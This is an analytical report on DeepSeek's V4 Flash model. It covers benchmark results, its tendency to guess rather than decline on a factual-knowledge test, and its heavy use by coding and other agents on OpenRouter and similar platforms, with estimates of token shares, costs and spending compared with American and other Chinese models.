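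GDPval-AA compares models' work on tasks from professions such as finance, law and healthcare. On the usual rating scale, V4 Pro's 159-point lead over V4 Flash implies it would win about 71% of direct comparisons between the two. GPT-5.4's rating of 1674 implies it would win 83% against V4 Flash. But V4 Flash was ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was rated 1314.

### How far to trust the scores

DeepSeek ran most of these tests itself. For the coding agent tests, it used its own software, which gave the models a command line, a file editor, and up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context. Customers who use different agent software may get different results.

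GDPval-AA is an exception because it is Artificial Analysis' own test. Artificial Analysis listed V4 Flash at 1388 when the model came out, a negligible seven points below the figure in DeepSeek's paper.

Artificial Analysis also repeated some of the other tests, and OpenRouter publishes the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, V4 Flash scored 7.8% without reasoning, 30.3% with high reasoning effort and 34.8% with maximum effort, all within a point of DeepSeek's figures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its scores were within 1.3 points of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's numbers for question-and-answer tests therefore seem reliable. These checks are weaker evidence about its numbers for agent tests, because the software around the model affects those scores more.

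V4 Flash scored 47 at maximum reasoning on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in April, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. V3.2 scored 42, V4 Pro scored 52, and Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model, scored 54.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

Artificial Analysis found a 96% hallucination rate for V4 Flash on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. Of the questions V4 Flash didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to 96% rather than declining. V4 Pro's rate was 94%.

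The rate does not mean that 96% of V4 Flash's answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash (Non-reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* explains that the test also has an overall index, which rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize refusals. A model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores zero on this index, and V4 Flash scored −23.

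Taking the index as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the two figures are enough to estimate how often V4 Flash was right. If c is the proportion of correct answers, the proportion of wrong ones is 0.96(1 − c), so:

c − 0.96(1 − c) = −0.23

This gives c ≈ 0.37, so V4 Flash answered about 37% of the questions correctly and 60% incorrectly, and declined only 2% or 3%. The same calculation for V4 Pro, which scored −10, gives 43% correct and 53% incorrect. If V4 Flash had declined half the questions it got wrong, its index would have been about +7.

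V4 Flash's low score on SimpleQA-Verified makes this habit of guessing more harmful. The model stores fewer facts than larger models do, so it has more chances to guess, and getting an answer doesn't show a customer whether it is correct or a guess.

### Which work suits V4 Flash

V4 Flash is a good choice when the prompt contains the necessary information and the customer can check the result. Code with automatic tests is the clearest example. Sorting or extracting information from documents also fits, because the documents supply the facts and the high concurrency limit helps with large volumes.

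Whether these jobs need reasoning depends on how complicated the instructions are. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, V4 Flash's score fell from 79.2% at maximum reasoning to 47.2% with reasoning off. A customer who wants output in a strict format should probably leave reasoning on or check the format automatically. On τ²-Bench Telecom, a simulated customer service test with tools, turning reasoning off made almost no difference (95.0% and 94.4%).

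V4 Flash is a poor choice for answering medical, legal or historical questions from memory, especially if nobody checks the answers. Search helps somewhat, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 34.8% to 45.1% with web search and a programming tool. Judging by the scores, V4 Pro or one of the stronger closed models is a better choice for difficult web research or long unattended jobs in a command line.

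### The July 31 version and V4.1 Flash

The version that DeepSeek released on July 31, V4 Flash 0731, was much better at agent tasks. It scored 50 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 40 for the April version and 44 for the April V4 Pro, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. (Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index since April, so the April version's fall from 47 to 40 is not a loss of ability.)

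DeepSeek attributed most of the improvement to a new round of fine-tuning and left the architecture and size unchanged. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an updated edition of the command-line test, V4 Flash went from 61.8% to 82.7%. Its earlier weakness on Terminal-Bench was therefore not due to its small size alone.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored one point higher than V4 Flash 0731 on the index, and Gemini 3.6 Flash tied it. Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model, scored 57. It was also the only open-weight model ahead of V4 Flash 0731 on a new version of GDPval-AA, with a rating of 1685 to V4 Flash's 1558. The strongest closed models of the summer, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored higher than V4 Flash 0731 on the index. In August, an update to V4 Pro scored 53, which put it back ahead of V4 Flash.

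Reasoning still made a large difference. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, asked the new version for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. At the default setting, it drew a bicycle in disconnected pieces with the pelican hovering above. At high reasoning, it drew the pelican holding the handlebars with a foot on the pedal. Two drawings are very little evidence, but they fit the pattern in the test scores.

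The speed of V4 Flash 0731 varied widely by provider. Artificial Analysis measured 390 tokens per second at PrimaLabs and 66 at DeepInfra. A 500-token answer preceded by about 2,000 reasoning tokens took 7 seconds at PrimaLabs and 39 at DeepInfra.

In late November, DeepInfra had the shortest wait for an answer at 9 seconds, compared with 138 seconds at SiliconFlow (Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*). These figures are for maximum reasoning and a mix of single questions and agent steps. But 2.4% of requests to DeepInfra and 5% of requests to DigitalOcean failed. If failures are independent, an agent that makes 30 calls to DigitalOcean has a 79% chance of at least one failure. Switching to another provider after a failure can also mean losing the cache.

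V4.1 Flash, which replaced V4 Flash on DeepSeek's own API in September, was also quick without reasoning. The October 17 update began answering in 0.92 seconds, less than half the time the August V4 Pro took, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek*. At high reasoning, it took 20 seconds to begin. Providers on OpenRouter ran V4.1 Flash at 38 to 234 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis considered the October update at maximum reasoning the best balance of intelligence and cost among DeepSeek's models.

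By late 2026, Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests in its index with harder ones. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the April V4 Flash solved 2.5% of the tasks at the maximum reasoning setting and 3.0% at the high setting, far below what evaluators by then expected of a leading agent.

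## What developers and agents used it for

Most of V4 Flash's traffic on OpenRouter in May 2026 probably came from agents. OpenRouter studied its request logs from January 1 to June 14, which cover more than 450 trillion tokens. It found that by the end of May V4 Flash processed 70% of the tokens that agents sent to DeepSeek's models. People who used DeepSeek's models by hand mostly stayed with V3.2.

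### How OpenRouter tells agents from people

OpenRouter classifies traffic as agentic, mixed or human based on the pattern of requests. It gives each API key, the code that identifies a customer's program, a weighted score based on seven signals. The study names three: how often requests involve tool calls, how many turns a conversation has, and how much time passes between requests. A coding agent might make 30 calls a few seconds apart and use a tool in almost every one, while someone chatting with a model stops to read each answer and type the next question.

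OpenRouter gives each key a single score, so all of a key's tokens go into the same category. Suppose a small company uses one key for a coding agent that sends 80 million tokens a month and a customer chat that sends 20 million. If OpenRouter judges the agent's pattern dominant, it counts all 100 million tokens as agentic. A role-play site that sends thousands of people's messages through one key could also look automated, because the requests arrive so close together. A script that summarizes unrelated documents doesn't fit any category well, because it involves no human typing, tools or long conversations.

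These errors can go in either direction. They probably matter little for a figure as high as 70%, but they make it harder to date when agents overtook people. OpenRouter puts this around February 1. By August, agents were using nearly five times as many tokens as people, and their usage had grown roughly fourteenfold since February, according to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*. If the two groups were about equal in early February, human use must have nearly tripled by August.

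Agents account for a much smaller share of requests than of tokens, because an agentic request uses about 15 times as many tokens as a human one. When the two groups used equal numbers of tokens, agents made about one request in 16, excluding the mixed category. At five times as many tokens as humans, agents would make one in four.

### Who moved to V4 Flash

The 70% figure is V4 Flash's share of DeepSeek's agentic tokens, not of all agentic tokens on OpenRouter. The other 30% went to DeepSeek's other models, such as V4 Pro and V3.2. Still, V4 Flash had been out for barely five weeks, so agent developers had switched quickly.

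People who used V3.2 for chat or role-play had less reason to switch than agent developers did. A chat uses few tokens, so a lower price saves little, and a role-play user who likes V3.2's writing may not want a different model. Agent developers have larger bills and can often change models by editing one line of a settings file. OpenRouter doesn't test these explanations, but they fit the usage pattern.

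OpenRouter also compared types of customer and found that, by early June, hobbyists were sending nearly a third of their tokens to DeepSeek. It defines hobbyists as customers who typically make heavy use of consumer apps for role-play, general chat or personal agents, so their traffic can be agentic. The figure covers all of DeepSeek's models, and some of those tokens may have gone to V3.2.

Large organizations and companies built around AI also sent DeepSeek much more traffic than at the start of the year. OpenRouter, which had thought they might prefer the best closed models, concludes that organizations of all sizes now trust DeepSeek with real agentic work. But token counts are weak evidence of trust. A large company's traffic could rise just as much if it were testing V4 Flash on non-sensitive data, or if a few employees ran agents all day.

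### Why agents favour a cheap model

An agent sends the whole conversation again at every step. If its first request has S tokens, each step adds a tokens and the model writes o tokens per call, then after n calls:

total input = n × S + a × n(n − 1)/2

total output = n × o

In the earlier example of an agent that makes 20 calls, S is 10,000, a is 1,000 and o is 200. The agent uses 390,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, so 99% of the total is input. With 40 calls, the output doubles to 8,000 tokens, but the input triples to 1.18 million.

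V4 Flash's 98% input share is close to what this formula gives. Output includes reasoning, so the answers people read are an even smaller share of the text. On the day soon after release when OpenRouter recorded 46 input tokens for every output token, the ratio was about 870 to one with reasoning excluded from the output. OhmyNews' *더 강력하고 더 저렴해진 딥시크 V4.1 플래시*, a Korean article about V4.1 Flash, explains why coding agents produce such ratios. An agent fixing a bug reads tens of thousands of tokens of code, search results and error messages, and may finish with a reply of a few dozen words.

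Cached prompts make up more than 85% of agents' tokens, according to PPC Land. Without them, agents in August would have used about three quarters as many tokens as people did, instead of five times as many. (Some of the human tokens were cached too, so this understates the agents' share of new text.)

The cost of a step depends mostly on the length of the conversation and very little on how hard the step is. A model can rerun the tests with one line of output, but it still has to receive the whole conversation so far. With an expensive model, the developer pays a high rate for all of that text, even when almost any model could have chosen the next step.

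When a program can check the work, developers can also have a cheap model retry until it passes. The 30-call session costs 1.7 cents with V4 Flash and $1.34 with GPT-5.5, so 20 attempts with V4 Flash would cost about a quarter as much as one with GPT-5.5. Retrying helps only if a new attempt has a reasonable chance of success, since a model will probably fail all 20 times if the problem is too hard for it.

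The stronger model is better suited to long tasks without such checks, because small error rates compound. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 74% chance of completing 30 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 97%. If a mistake early in the task ruins hours of later work, the saving on tokens may not be worth it.

Failed attempts also add to a model's token count. *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* (Smith, 2026) cites research on coding agents that found token use varied widely between runs of the same task, and using more tokens did not reliably improve accuracy. Some of V4 Flash's tokens in May must therefore have come from agents that were stuck.

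### The apps behind the traffic

Apps opt in to OpenRouter's usage tracking by adding two headers, which are short labels sent with each request (Willison, 2025). Willison's plugin does this, so OpenRouter adds up the usage of everyone who has installed it. A single "app" in the rankings may therefore represent thousands of people with separate accounts.

On May 26, the largest app on OpenRouter was Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research. Smith reported that it had processed 629 billion tokens in a day, or about 15% of OpenRouter's daily average the week before. OpenClaw, an agent people can control through messaging apps, processed 154 billion. Hermes Agent remembers earlier sessions, runs scheduled jobs, has more than 40 tools and can start other agents, so one instruction can lead to many model calls.

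Coding apps were also heavy users of OpenRouter. A ranking from about the start of May by opcldatabase.pages.dev (2026) put Kilo Code first, Hermes Agent second and Claude Code third, with about 55% of coding tokens between them. These totals cover all models, so the three apps are likely sources of V4 Flash's traffic, but the ranking doesn't show how much each sent to it.

Figures for V4 Flash itself are available for some smaller apps. CodeSOTA's *TeleClaw* (2026) reports that the app TeleClaw sent V4 Flash 36.1 billion tokens in the 30 days before June 23, which was 99.4% of its traffic. V4 Flash was also the most-used model in Aider, a command-line coding assistant, with 768 million tokens (CodeSOTA's *Aider* (2026)). Together, these amounts are equal to only about 0.2% of the roughly 16 trillion tokens V4 Flash processed in the four weeks to June 21.

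Hermes Agent is the most likely large source of V4 Flash's traffic in May. In November, the app's two most-used models were versions of V4.1 Flash, with 12.7 trillion and 9.17 trillion tokens in a month, according to OpenRouter's *Hermes Agent*. V4 Flash 0731 was ninth with 1.7 trillion. Together, the three accounted for more than half of the tokens used by the app's top ten models. OpenRouter counted about 240 trillion tokens for the two V4.1 Flash versions over a month in the autumn, so Hermes Agent may have supplied roughly a tenth of their traffic. It could have been as important to V4 Flash in May, but its users' habits may have changed by November.

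### Dividing work between cheap and expensive models

Asplund found that developers were increasingly replacing the most expensive models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks. Coding tools and hosting platforms had begun to add model routing, which sends each request to a suitable model.

Aider's users ran both cheap and expensive models. V4 Flash had 13.4% of the app's tokens in June and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 12.9%, but CodeSOTA estimated that V4 Flash accounted for 0.5% of the cost and Claude for 25%. By that estimate, Claude cost about 50 times as much per token.

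CodeSOTA's estimate uses list prices without cache discounts and assumes that 28% of the tokens are output, far more than in most agent traffic. With 2% output, Claude would cost about 34 times as much as V4 Flash. CodeSOTA also put TeleClaw's V4 Flash bill at around $4,000 a month, but with 2% output and DeepSeek's effective price in May, the same tokens would have cost about $840.

Hermes Agent had a similar mix in the spring, apparently before V4 came out. Claude Opus 4.6 processed 106 billion of the app's 1.96 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 5%, but made up 35.7% of the estimated cost (CodeSOTA's *Hermes Agent*). Users were still using an expensive model for part of their work in November, when Claude Opus 5.5 was tenth on the app's list with 1.32 trillion tokens.

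Totals for an app don't show whether the same people used both models. Some of Aider's users may have sent everything to V4 Flash while others sent everything to Claude. TeleClaw comes closest to using a single model, with only about 1.2 million tokens going to Claude Opus 4.6 in the month. The app may have saved the expensive model for rare hard cases, or a few users may have chosen it themselves.

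In *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, Minevich (2026) recommends sending the hardest and most regulated tasks to the leading models and high-volume tasks to efficient open ones. Minevich, who works with the venture capital firm Mayfield, says companies that do this cut the cost of most of their workloads by 60% to 90%. He doesn't name the companies, but savings of that size are plausible.

Suppose GPT-5.5 plans the work in the first call of the 30-call session and reviews it in the last, while V4 Flash makes the other 28 calls. The plan costs 6.5 cents, V4 Flash's calls 1.6 cents and the review 31 cents, or about 39 cents in total. This is 71% less than using GPT-5.5 throughout.

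The review is expensive because GPT-5.5 hasn't processed 58,000 of the 68,000 tokens in the conversation, so it can't load them from its cache. If V4 Flash first condensed the work into 10,000 tokens, the review would cost 6.5 cents and the whole session about 15 cents, a saving of 89%, but the reviewer might then miss a mistake that the summary left out. Switching back and forth also reduces the saving, because each model has to process what the other added.

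### Data policy and legal limits

Developers had to let DeepSeek train on their prompts to get its effective price of $0.018 per million input tokens in May. This may not matter to someone processing public documents, but a company may have promised its customers that it won't share their data this way.

The remedy is to use another provider, which costs more. In November, other hosts of the April version had effective input prices of about $0.040 to $0.11, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423*. The cheapest, which handled 38.5% of the model's tokens, had a cache hit rate of about 70%, compared with roughly 89% at DeepSeek in May.

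The kind of work may explain part of this difference. By November, many agents had moved to newer versions, and the April version was handling a large number of short requests. But the cheapest host also charged $0.018 for cached input, more than six times DeepSeek's May price. Even at an 89% hit rate, its effective price would have been about $0.026.

The extra cost of using another host is small in absolute terms. For a billion tokens, 98% of them input, a customer would have paid about $23 at DeepSeek's May prices and between $42 and $120 at the November hosts. A business with a good reason to keep its prompts away from DeepSeek can usually afford that. Most of the hosts were available more than 99.5% of the time, but one was available only 93.4%.

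Some organizations can't send data to China. They can restrict their requests to hosts in countries they accept, but they have to check each host, and OpenRouter's automatic choice may not meet their rules. In November, OpenRouter did not offer the April version through its routing within the EU, so a customer that had to keep data in the EU would have needed a separate arrangement with a European host.

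An organization can also run the model itself, since the weights are open. Minevich argues that this removes much of the concern about data leaving the country, which has limited the use of Chinese-hosted models in regulated Western industries. But the organization then has to pay for the chips even when they are idle. With little traffic, it could easily pay more per token than for a closed model.

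None of these remedies, including moving V4 Flash to an American server, helps a contractor whose client forbids Chinese models. Minevich wrote in August that the US Congress was inclined to restrict Chinese models on security grounds. He opposed a general ban but thought caution was justified for sensitive government and defence work.

By October, such customers had at least one cheap alternative. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Luna for $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, less than DeepSeek's off-peak prices for uncached input and output on V4.1 Flash. Amplifying (2026) described Luna as an option for routine work and high-volume agent tasks.

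### Free and paid use on OpenCode

Developers paid for 3 trillion of the 8 trillion tokens that TechNode reported for V4 Flash on OpenCode's platform on August 1. The paid tokens alone were almost three times V4 Flash's daily average on OpenRouter that week.

The other 5 trillion came from free trials, which show that developers were willing to try the model, but not how much they would have used it at the normal price. August 1 was also the day after DeepSeek released V4 Flash 0731, so curiosity about the update may have raised the total.

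OpenCode's *Model Data* (2026) includes cached tokens in its count. It lists 6.2 trillion cached input tokens and 177 billion uncached ones, a cache ratio of 97%. Their sum matches that week's total for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor, so the ratio probably describes that model. If V4 Flash's ratio in August was similar, only a few hundred billion of the 8 trillion tokens were new text.

OpenCode also publishes approximate user numbers, which OpenRouter's model ranking doesn't include. The table covers November 3, when V4.1 Flash had already replaced V4 Flash as OpenCode's main DeepSeek model. The last column is calculated from the other two.

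| Model | Tokens | Users | Tokens per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash | 27 trillion | 180,000 | 150 million |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor | 1.1 trillion | 9,300 | 118 million |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.0 trillion | 32,000 | 31 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | 187 billion | 48,000 | 3.9 million |
| V4 Pro | 158 billion | 9,400 | 17 million |

V4.1 Flash processed 144 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Luna but had fewer than four times as many users. Its average user therefore used more than 36 times as many tokens, though a small number of people running many agents could account for much of the total. Of the people who used V4.1 Flash in one week, 72.8% used it again the next, the third-highest rate among the models OpenCode lists.

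### OpenRouter's interest in the findings

OpenRouter sells access to the models it studies. It has no simple reason to promote V4 Flash, because it charges a percentage fee and so earns more per token from expensive models. But it benefits when agents use more tokens and when developers believe they need several models. Developers also have more reason to use a marketplace for an open-weight model with more than a dozen hosts than for a closed model they can buy directly from its maker.

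The timing may have mattered too. The study's data ends on June 14, about two weeks after OpenRouter announced a funding round and two months before it announced its sale to Stripe. During the talks, Asplund reported a possible price of roughly $10 billion. Evidence that OpenRouter's traffic reflected an important change in the industry would have helped the company with investors and buyers.

OpenRouter states in the study that its shares measure tokens, not spending. The logs can't fully support some of its other conclusions. For example, OpenRouter calls V4 the first DeepSeek model good enough for agentic work, but DeepSeek also cut the price of cached input by 90% three days after the release. Developers might have moved their agents to V4 Flash largely because of that discount. OpenRouter predicts that cheap open models will keep gaining tokens.

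SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*, based on a talk with OpenRouter's chief operating officer, estimates that OpenRouter handles about 1% of all AI model use worldwide. SaaStr considers OpenRouter's data a fair guide to global trends because half the volume comes from the US and half from elsewhere. But that split doesn't make its customers typical, since developers who choose a marketplace probably care more than most about comparing prices and switching models. Companies with a direct contract or a coding subscription may behave quite differently.

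The August comparison of agents and people also uses OpenRouter's data, so it isn't an independent check. *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026) attributes that comparison to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenCode's figures come from a separate platform and support part of the account, since DeepSeek's Flash models were heavily used there too. But OpenCode is itself a coding agent, so its data can't show how agents compare with people who chat.

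## V4 Flash's share of Chinese models' traffic and of spending

In the week of May 18–24, V4 Flash processed about 12% of all tokens on OpenRouter and probably between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens that went to Chinese models. It probably accounted for only around 1% of customers' spending.

Published shares for V4 Flash, DeepSeek and Chinese models vary widely, mostly because sources calculate them from different totals. The most quoted total is National Business Daily's weekly "Chinese total", which leaves out most Chinese models.

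### V4 Flash and the other Chinese models

OpenRouter's main chart names the nine most-used models and groups the rest as "Others". The newspaper's Chinese total includes only the Chinese models that the chart names. Five were named in one March week, according to *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026). The Chinese total therefore excludes a Chinese model in fifteenth place, although the platform's total includes its tokens.

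The table shows V4 Flash's tokens as a share of both totals, with token counts in trillions. The figures for the first week of June come from Assodigitale's *Su OpenRouter i modelli AI cinesi superano quelli Usa per sei settimane*. The platform total for the following week comes from NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*, and the totals in the last row come from 界面新闻.

| Week | V4 Flash | Listed Chinese models | All of OpenRouter | V4 Flash's share of listed Chinese tokens | V4 Flash's share of all tokens |
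|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–24 | 3.43 | – | 28.9 | – | 12% |
| June 1–7 | 3.69 | 14.19 | 36.1 | 26% | 10% |
| June 8–14 | 4.41 | 18.42 | 47.1 (to June 15) | 24% | 9% |
| July 6–12 | 5.22 | 27.58 | – | 19% | – |
| July 27–August 2 | 7.22 | 28.13 | 56.8 | 26% | 13% |

V4 Flash accounted for about a quarter of the tokens listed for Chinese models in most of these weeks. The exception was the week of July 6–12, when its share fell because Tencent was giving away Hy3. The free model made the Chinese total much larger, while V4 Flash's traffic hardly changed.

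V4 Flash's share of Chinese models' traffic in late May has to be estimated from the platform total of 28.9 trillion tokens. If Chinese models of all sizes accounted for half of that total, V4 Flash's share of the Chinese tokens was 24%, and its combined share with Hy3 preview was 45%. If Chinese models accounted for 60%, V4 Flash's share was 20%.

The June percentages are uncertain because sources disagree on OpenRouter's total traffic. NDTV Profit gives 44.6 trillion tokens for the week before the week of June 15, while Assodigitale gives 36.1 trillion for almost the same seven days. A one-day difference in dates can't explain the gap of 8.5 trillion, because OpenRouter processed less than that in a typical day. Using the higher total lowers V4 Flash's share of all tokens in the first week of June from 10% to 8%.

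### DeepSeek's share

V4 Flash made up about half of DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter. Caixin's AI-generated digest from May 25 put DeepSeek's share of all OpenRouter traffic at 23.1%. OpenRouter's study put it at nearly 20% at the start of June, and at 18% in a comparison of January with June.

The digest's 23.1% for DeepSeek's share would be weak evidence alone, because there is no explanation of what was counted or over which days, and the digest has the wrong date for V4 Flash's weekly total. But the figure fits the others well. V4 Flash's share of all tokens fell from 11.9% to 10.2% between the week of May 18 and the first week of June. If DeepSeek's share fell in the same proportion, it went from 23.1% to 19.9%, which matches OpenRouter's "nearly 20%". DeepSeek's traffic was still growing, but more slowly than the rest of the platform's.

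The 18% is lower, probably because it covers a longer period. OpenRouter's data ends on June 14, so its June figure presumably averages about two weeks. OpenRouter says DeepSeek's share doubled, based on its 9% share in January. The share had nearly quadrupled from 5% in February and March.

*Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), an analysis of OpenRouter's public daily data by the French business site JDN, found that DeepSeek had 18% to 24% of monthly tokens from June onwards. Its share over twelve months was 16.8%, the highest of any developer, followed by Anthropic with 12.1%. Monthly traffic grew about eighteenfold in the period JDN studied, so the recent months dominate these twelve-month shares.

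By autumn OpenRouter was also publishing each developer's share of requests, and it put DeepSeek's at 26.5% for the week beginning October 19. The two versions of V4.1 Flash processed about 28% of that week's tokens, so the two measures are nearly equal for DeepSeek. They differ much more for Tencent, which had 1.8% of requests but almost 5% of tokens from Hy4 preview alone. In the last full week of November, the two versions of V4.1 Flash processed about 45% of all tokens.

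### Chinese and American models

The 61% figure for Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens dates from February and March and covers only the ten most-used models. Outlets including Dataconomy reported it as a share of all tokens. Giveaways had also raised the count, with Cline and other coding tools offering the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 for free at the time.

The choice of total can change a share even more than that. The next table uses the newspaper's counting method for five weeks. The spring figures come from Coinlive and from *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, published by SUFE, a university in Shanghai. The October figures come from Global Times.

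| Week | Listed Chinese (trillion) | Listed American (trillion) | All of OpenRouter (trillion) | Chinese share of the listed tokens | Listed Chinese models' share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 30–April 5 | 12.96 | 3.03 | 27 | 81% | 48% |
| April 13–19 | 4.44 | 4.91 | 20.6 | 48% | 22% |
| June 1–7 | 14.19 | 3.2 | 36.1 | 82% | 39% |
| July 27–August 2 | 28.13 | 4.38 | 56.8 | 87% | 50% |
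| October 19–25 | 93.54 | 22.47 | 188 | 81% | 50% |

In the week to August 2, Chinese models accounted for 87% of the tokens used by listed models, and American models for 13%. That was 50% and 8% of all tokens on the platform. The other 42% or so went to models with too little traffic to make the list, many of them American.

JDN estimated that Chinese models had nearly two thirds of all tokens in July, which lets us divide up most of that remainder. Two thirds of 56.8 trillion is about 38 trillion, leaving about 19 trillion for all other models, including American ones. Chinese models therefore led by about two to one, compared with more than six to one among the listed models.

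The list counts only the top nine models, which favours companies that concentrate their traffic on one or two. Anthropic's customers, for example, were divided among several versions of Opus and Sonnet. When a model moves from tenth place to ninth, all its traffic is added to its country's figure. This may partly explain why the listed American total rose by 87% in the week to August 2, while traffic across the platform fell by 2%.

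Chinese models' lead can be dated from at least three points. Among the listed models, they were ahead from early March, fell behind in the week of April 13–19, and led again from the week of April 27, the first full week after V4's release. Global Times counted 26 consecutive weeks in the lead by October 25, which puts the start in that same April week. V4 Flash accounted for only 0.70 trillion tokens that week, so it didn't start the streak.

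JDN counted many more models and found a lasting Chinese lead from about March 19. OpenRouter wrote in its study that Chinese models passed American ones in token share "as of early June". That statement is part of a comparison between 2025 and 2026, so it may refer to the total for the year so far. American models were well ahead in January and February, and a daily Chinese lead that began in March could easily have taken until June to make up the difference. The dates may also differ because OpenRouter used its full request logs, while the daily data it publishes covers only the 50 most-used models and so misses some of the smaller American ones.

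Whether Chinese models needed V4 Flash to be ahead also depends on the total. Without it, the listed Chinese models would still have had 10.5 trillion tokens in the first week of June, more than three times the listed American total. But if the two countries were about level across all tokens, with some 18 trillion each, removing V4 Flash would have left Chinese models with about 44%. (Some of its users would presumably have chosen another Chinese model, so the real effect would have been smaller.)

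Free models explain only a small part of the Chinese lead. JDN calculated that free Chinese models had about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic. Leaving them out would reduce a two-thirds Chinese share to about 63%.

Two other measures can be mistaken for Chinese models' share of tokens. Tunguz, a venture investor, found that open-weight models had 69.1% of tokens in early June, but that figure excludes models not named in the data and includes open models from American companies such as Arcee. The five Chinese developers named in OpenRouter's October chart had 46% of requests.

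Companies sometimes test unreleased models on OpenRouter under invented names, so some tokens can't be assigned to a country. On August 26, these "stealth" models processed 4 trillion tokens, more than a fifth of the day's traffic, according to Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026). Identifying the maker of a single heavily used stealth model could change the Chinese share by several percentage points.

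By the end of November, the choice of total mattered less. DonanımHaber reported that about two thirds of OpenRouter's traffic went to Chinese models. The top three models, all Chinese, together had 56% of all tokens, so Chinese models had a majority even without counting any other Chinese models.

### The bill for a week of V4 Flash

V4 Flash's 3.43 trillion tokens in the week of May 18–24 would have cost about $80,000 at DeepSeek's effective price. The estimate assumes that 98% of the tokens were input:

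- 3.36 trillion input tokens at $0.018 per million: $60,500
- 68.6 billion output tokens at $0.28 per million: $19,200

With no cache hits, the input would have cost $0.14 per million tokens and the total would have been about $490,000. Neither figure includes OpenRouter's 5.5% fee.

The true bill was probably between the two, because many customers used other hosts, which charged more than DeepSeek for cached input. The State of AI reported average prices in the summer that help narrow the range. V4 Flash was processing 5.3 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter at about 6 cents per million, while Claude Opus 4.8 processed 2 trillion at about $1.37 per million. The Opus average is well below the roughly $5 per million that the previous Opus cost for uncached input alone, so these averages must include cache discounts.

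At 6 cents per million tokens, V4 Flash's traffic for the week in May would have cost about $206,000. OpenRouter's fee on that would have been about $11,000.

By the same averages, weekly spending in the summer was about $318,000 on V4 Flash and $2.74 million on Opus 4.8. Opus brought in more than eight times as much money with fewer than half as many tokens.

### Tokens and spending

OpenRouter says in its study that the sudden rise in V4's tokens "has not resulted in an identical spike in share of spend", but gives no percentage. Asplund's revenue estimate allows a rough calculation. If OpenRouter's $140 million a year came almost entirely from the 5.5% fee, customers were spending about $49 million a week in July. V4 Flash's $318,000 would be about 0.6% of that, when the model had roughly 9% of the tokens.

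Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, runs a competing marketplace called AI Gateway and publishes shares of both tokens and spending. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May. Almost all of that traffic went to V4 Flash and V4 Pro. The table adds figures for the next two months from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

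| Month | DeepSeek, tokens | DeepSeek, spending | Anthropic, tokens | Anthropic, spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | under 1% | under 0.2% | 26% | 61% |
| May | 17% | about 1% | 32% | 65% |
| June | 22.6% | under 4%, including three other open-weight developers | 32% | 61% |
| July | about 25% | little changed | 30% | 65% |

By these figures, the average Anthropic token in May cost about 35 times as much as the average DeepSeek token. The gap was similar among coding agents, where DeepSeek had 49% of tokens and 4% of the cost, and Anthropic 28% of tokens and 70% of the cost.

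In the July data, V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of all tokens on the gateway, 70% more than the next model, at a sixteenth of the average price. That works out to about 1.2% of spending, twice the estimate for OpenRouter but still very small.

Anthropic's sales rose even as DeepSeek grew. Total spending on the gateway rose by 43% in May and Anthropic's share of it also rose, so its customers spent about 52% more than in April. Google's share of tokens fell the most, from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July. Vercel found that most of the share Google lost in July went to DeepSeek, especially in personal assistants.

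Open-weight models can also win a larger share of spending. In July, the four open-weight developers that Vercel tracks more than doubled their combined share, to 8.6%. The whole increase came from the models of two other Chinese companies, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so its figures don't reflect negotiated discounts, which large customers of Anthropic or OpenAI may well have. Like OpenRouter, it profits when developers use several models. But its data comes from a different set of customers, and DeepSeek's share of tokens in May was similar on both services.

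Token counts and spending had already diverged before V4 came out. CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* estimated what 30 apps on OpenRouter spent in April. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro had the most tokens, but Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for $25.1 million of the apps' estimated $74.6 million in monthly spending, or about a third. CodeSOTA's dollar amounts are probably too high, but that error would be far too small to explain the difference between the two rankings.

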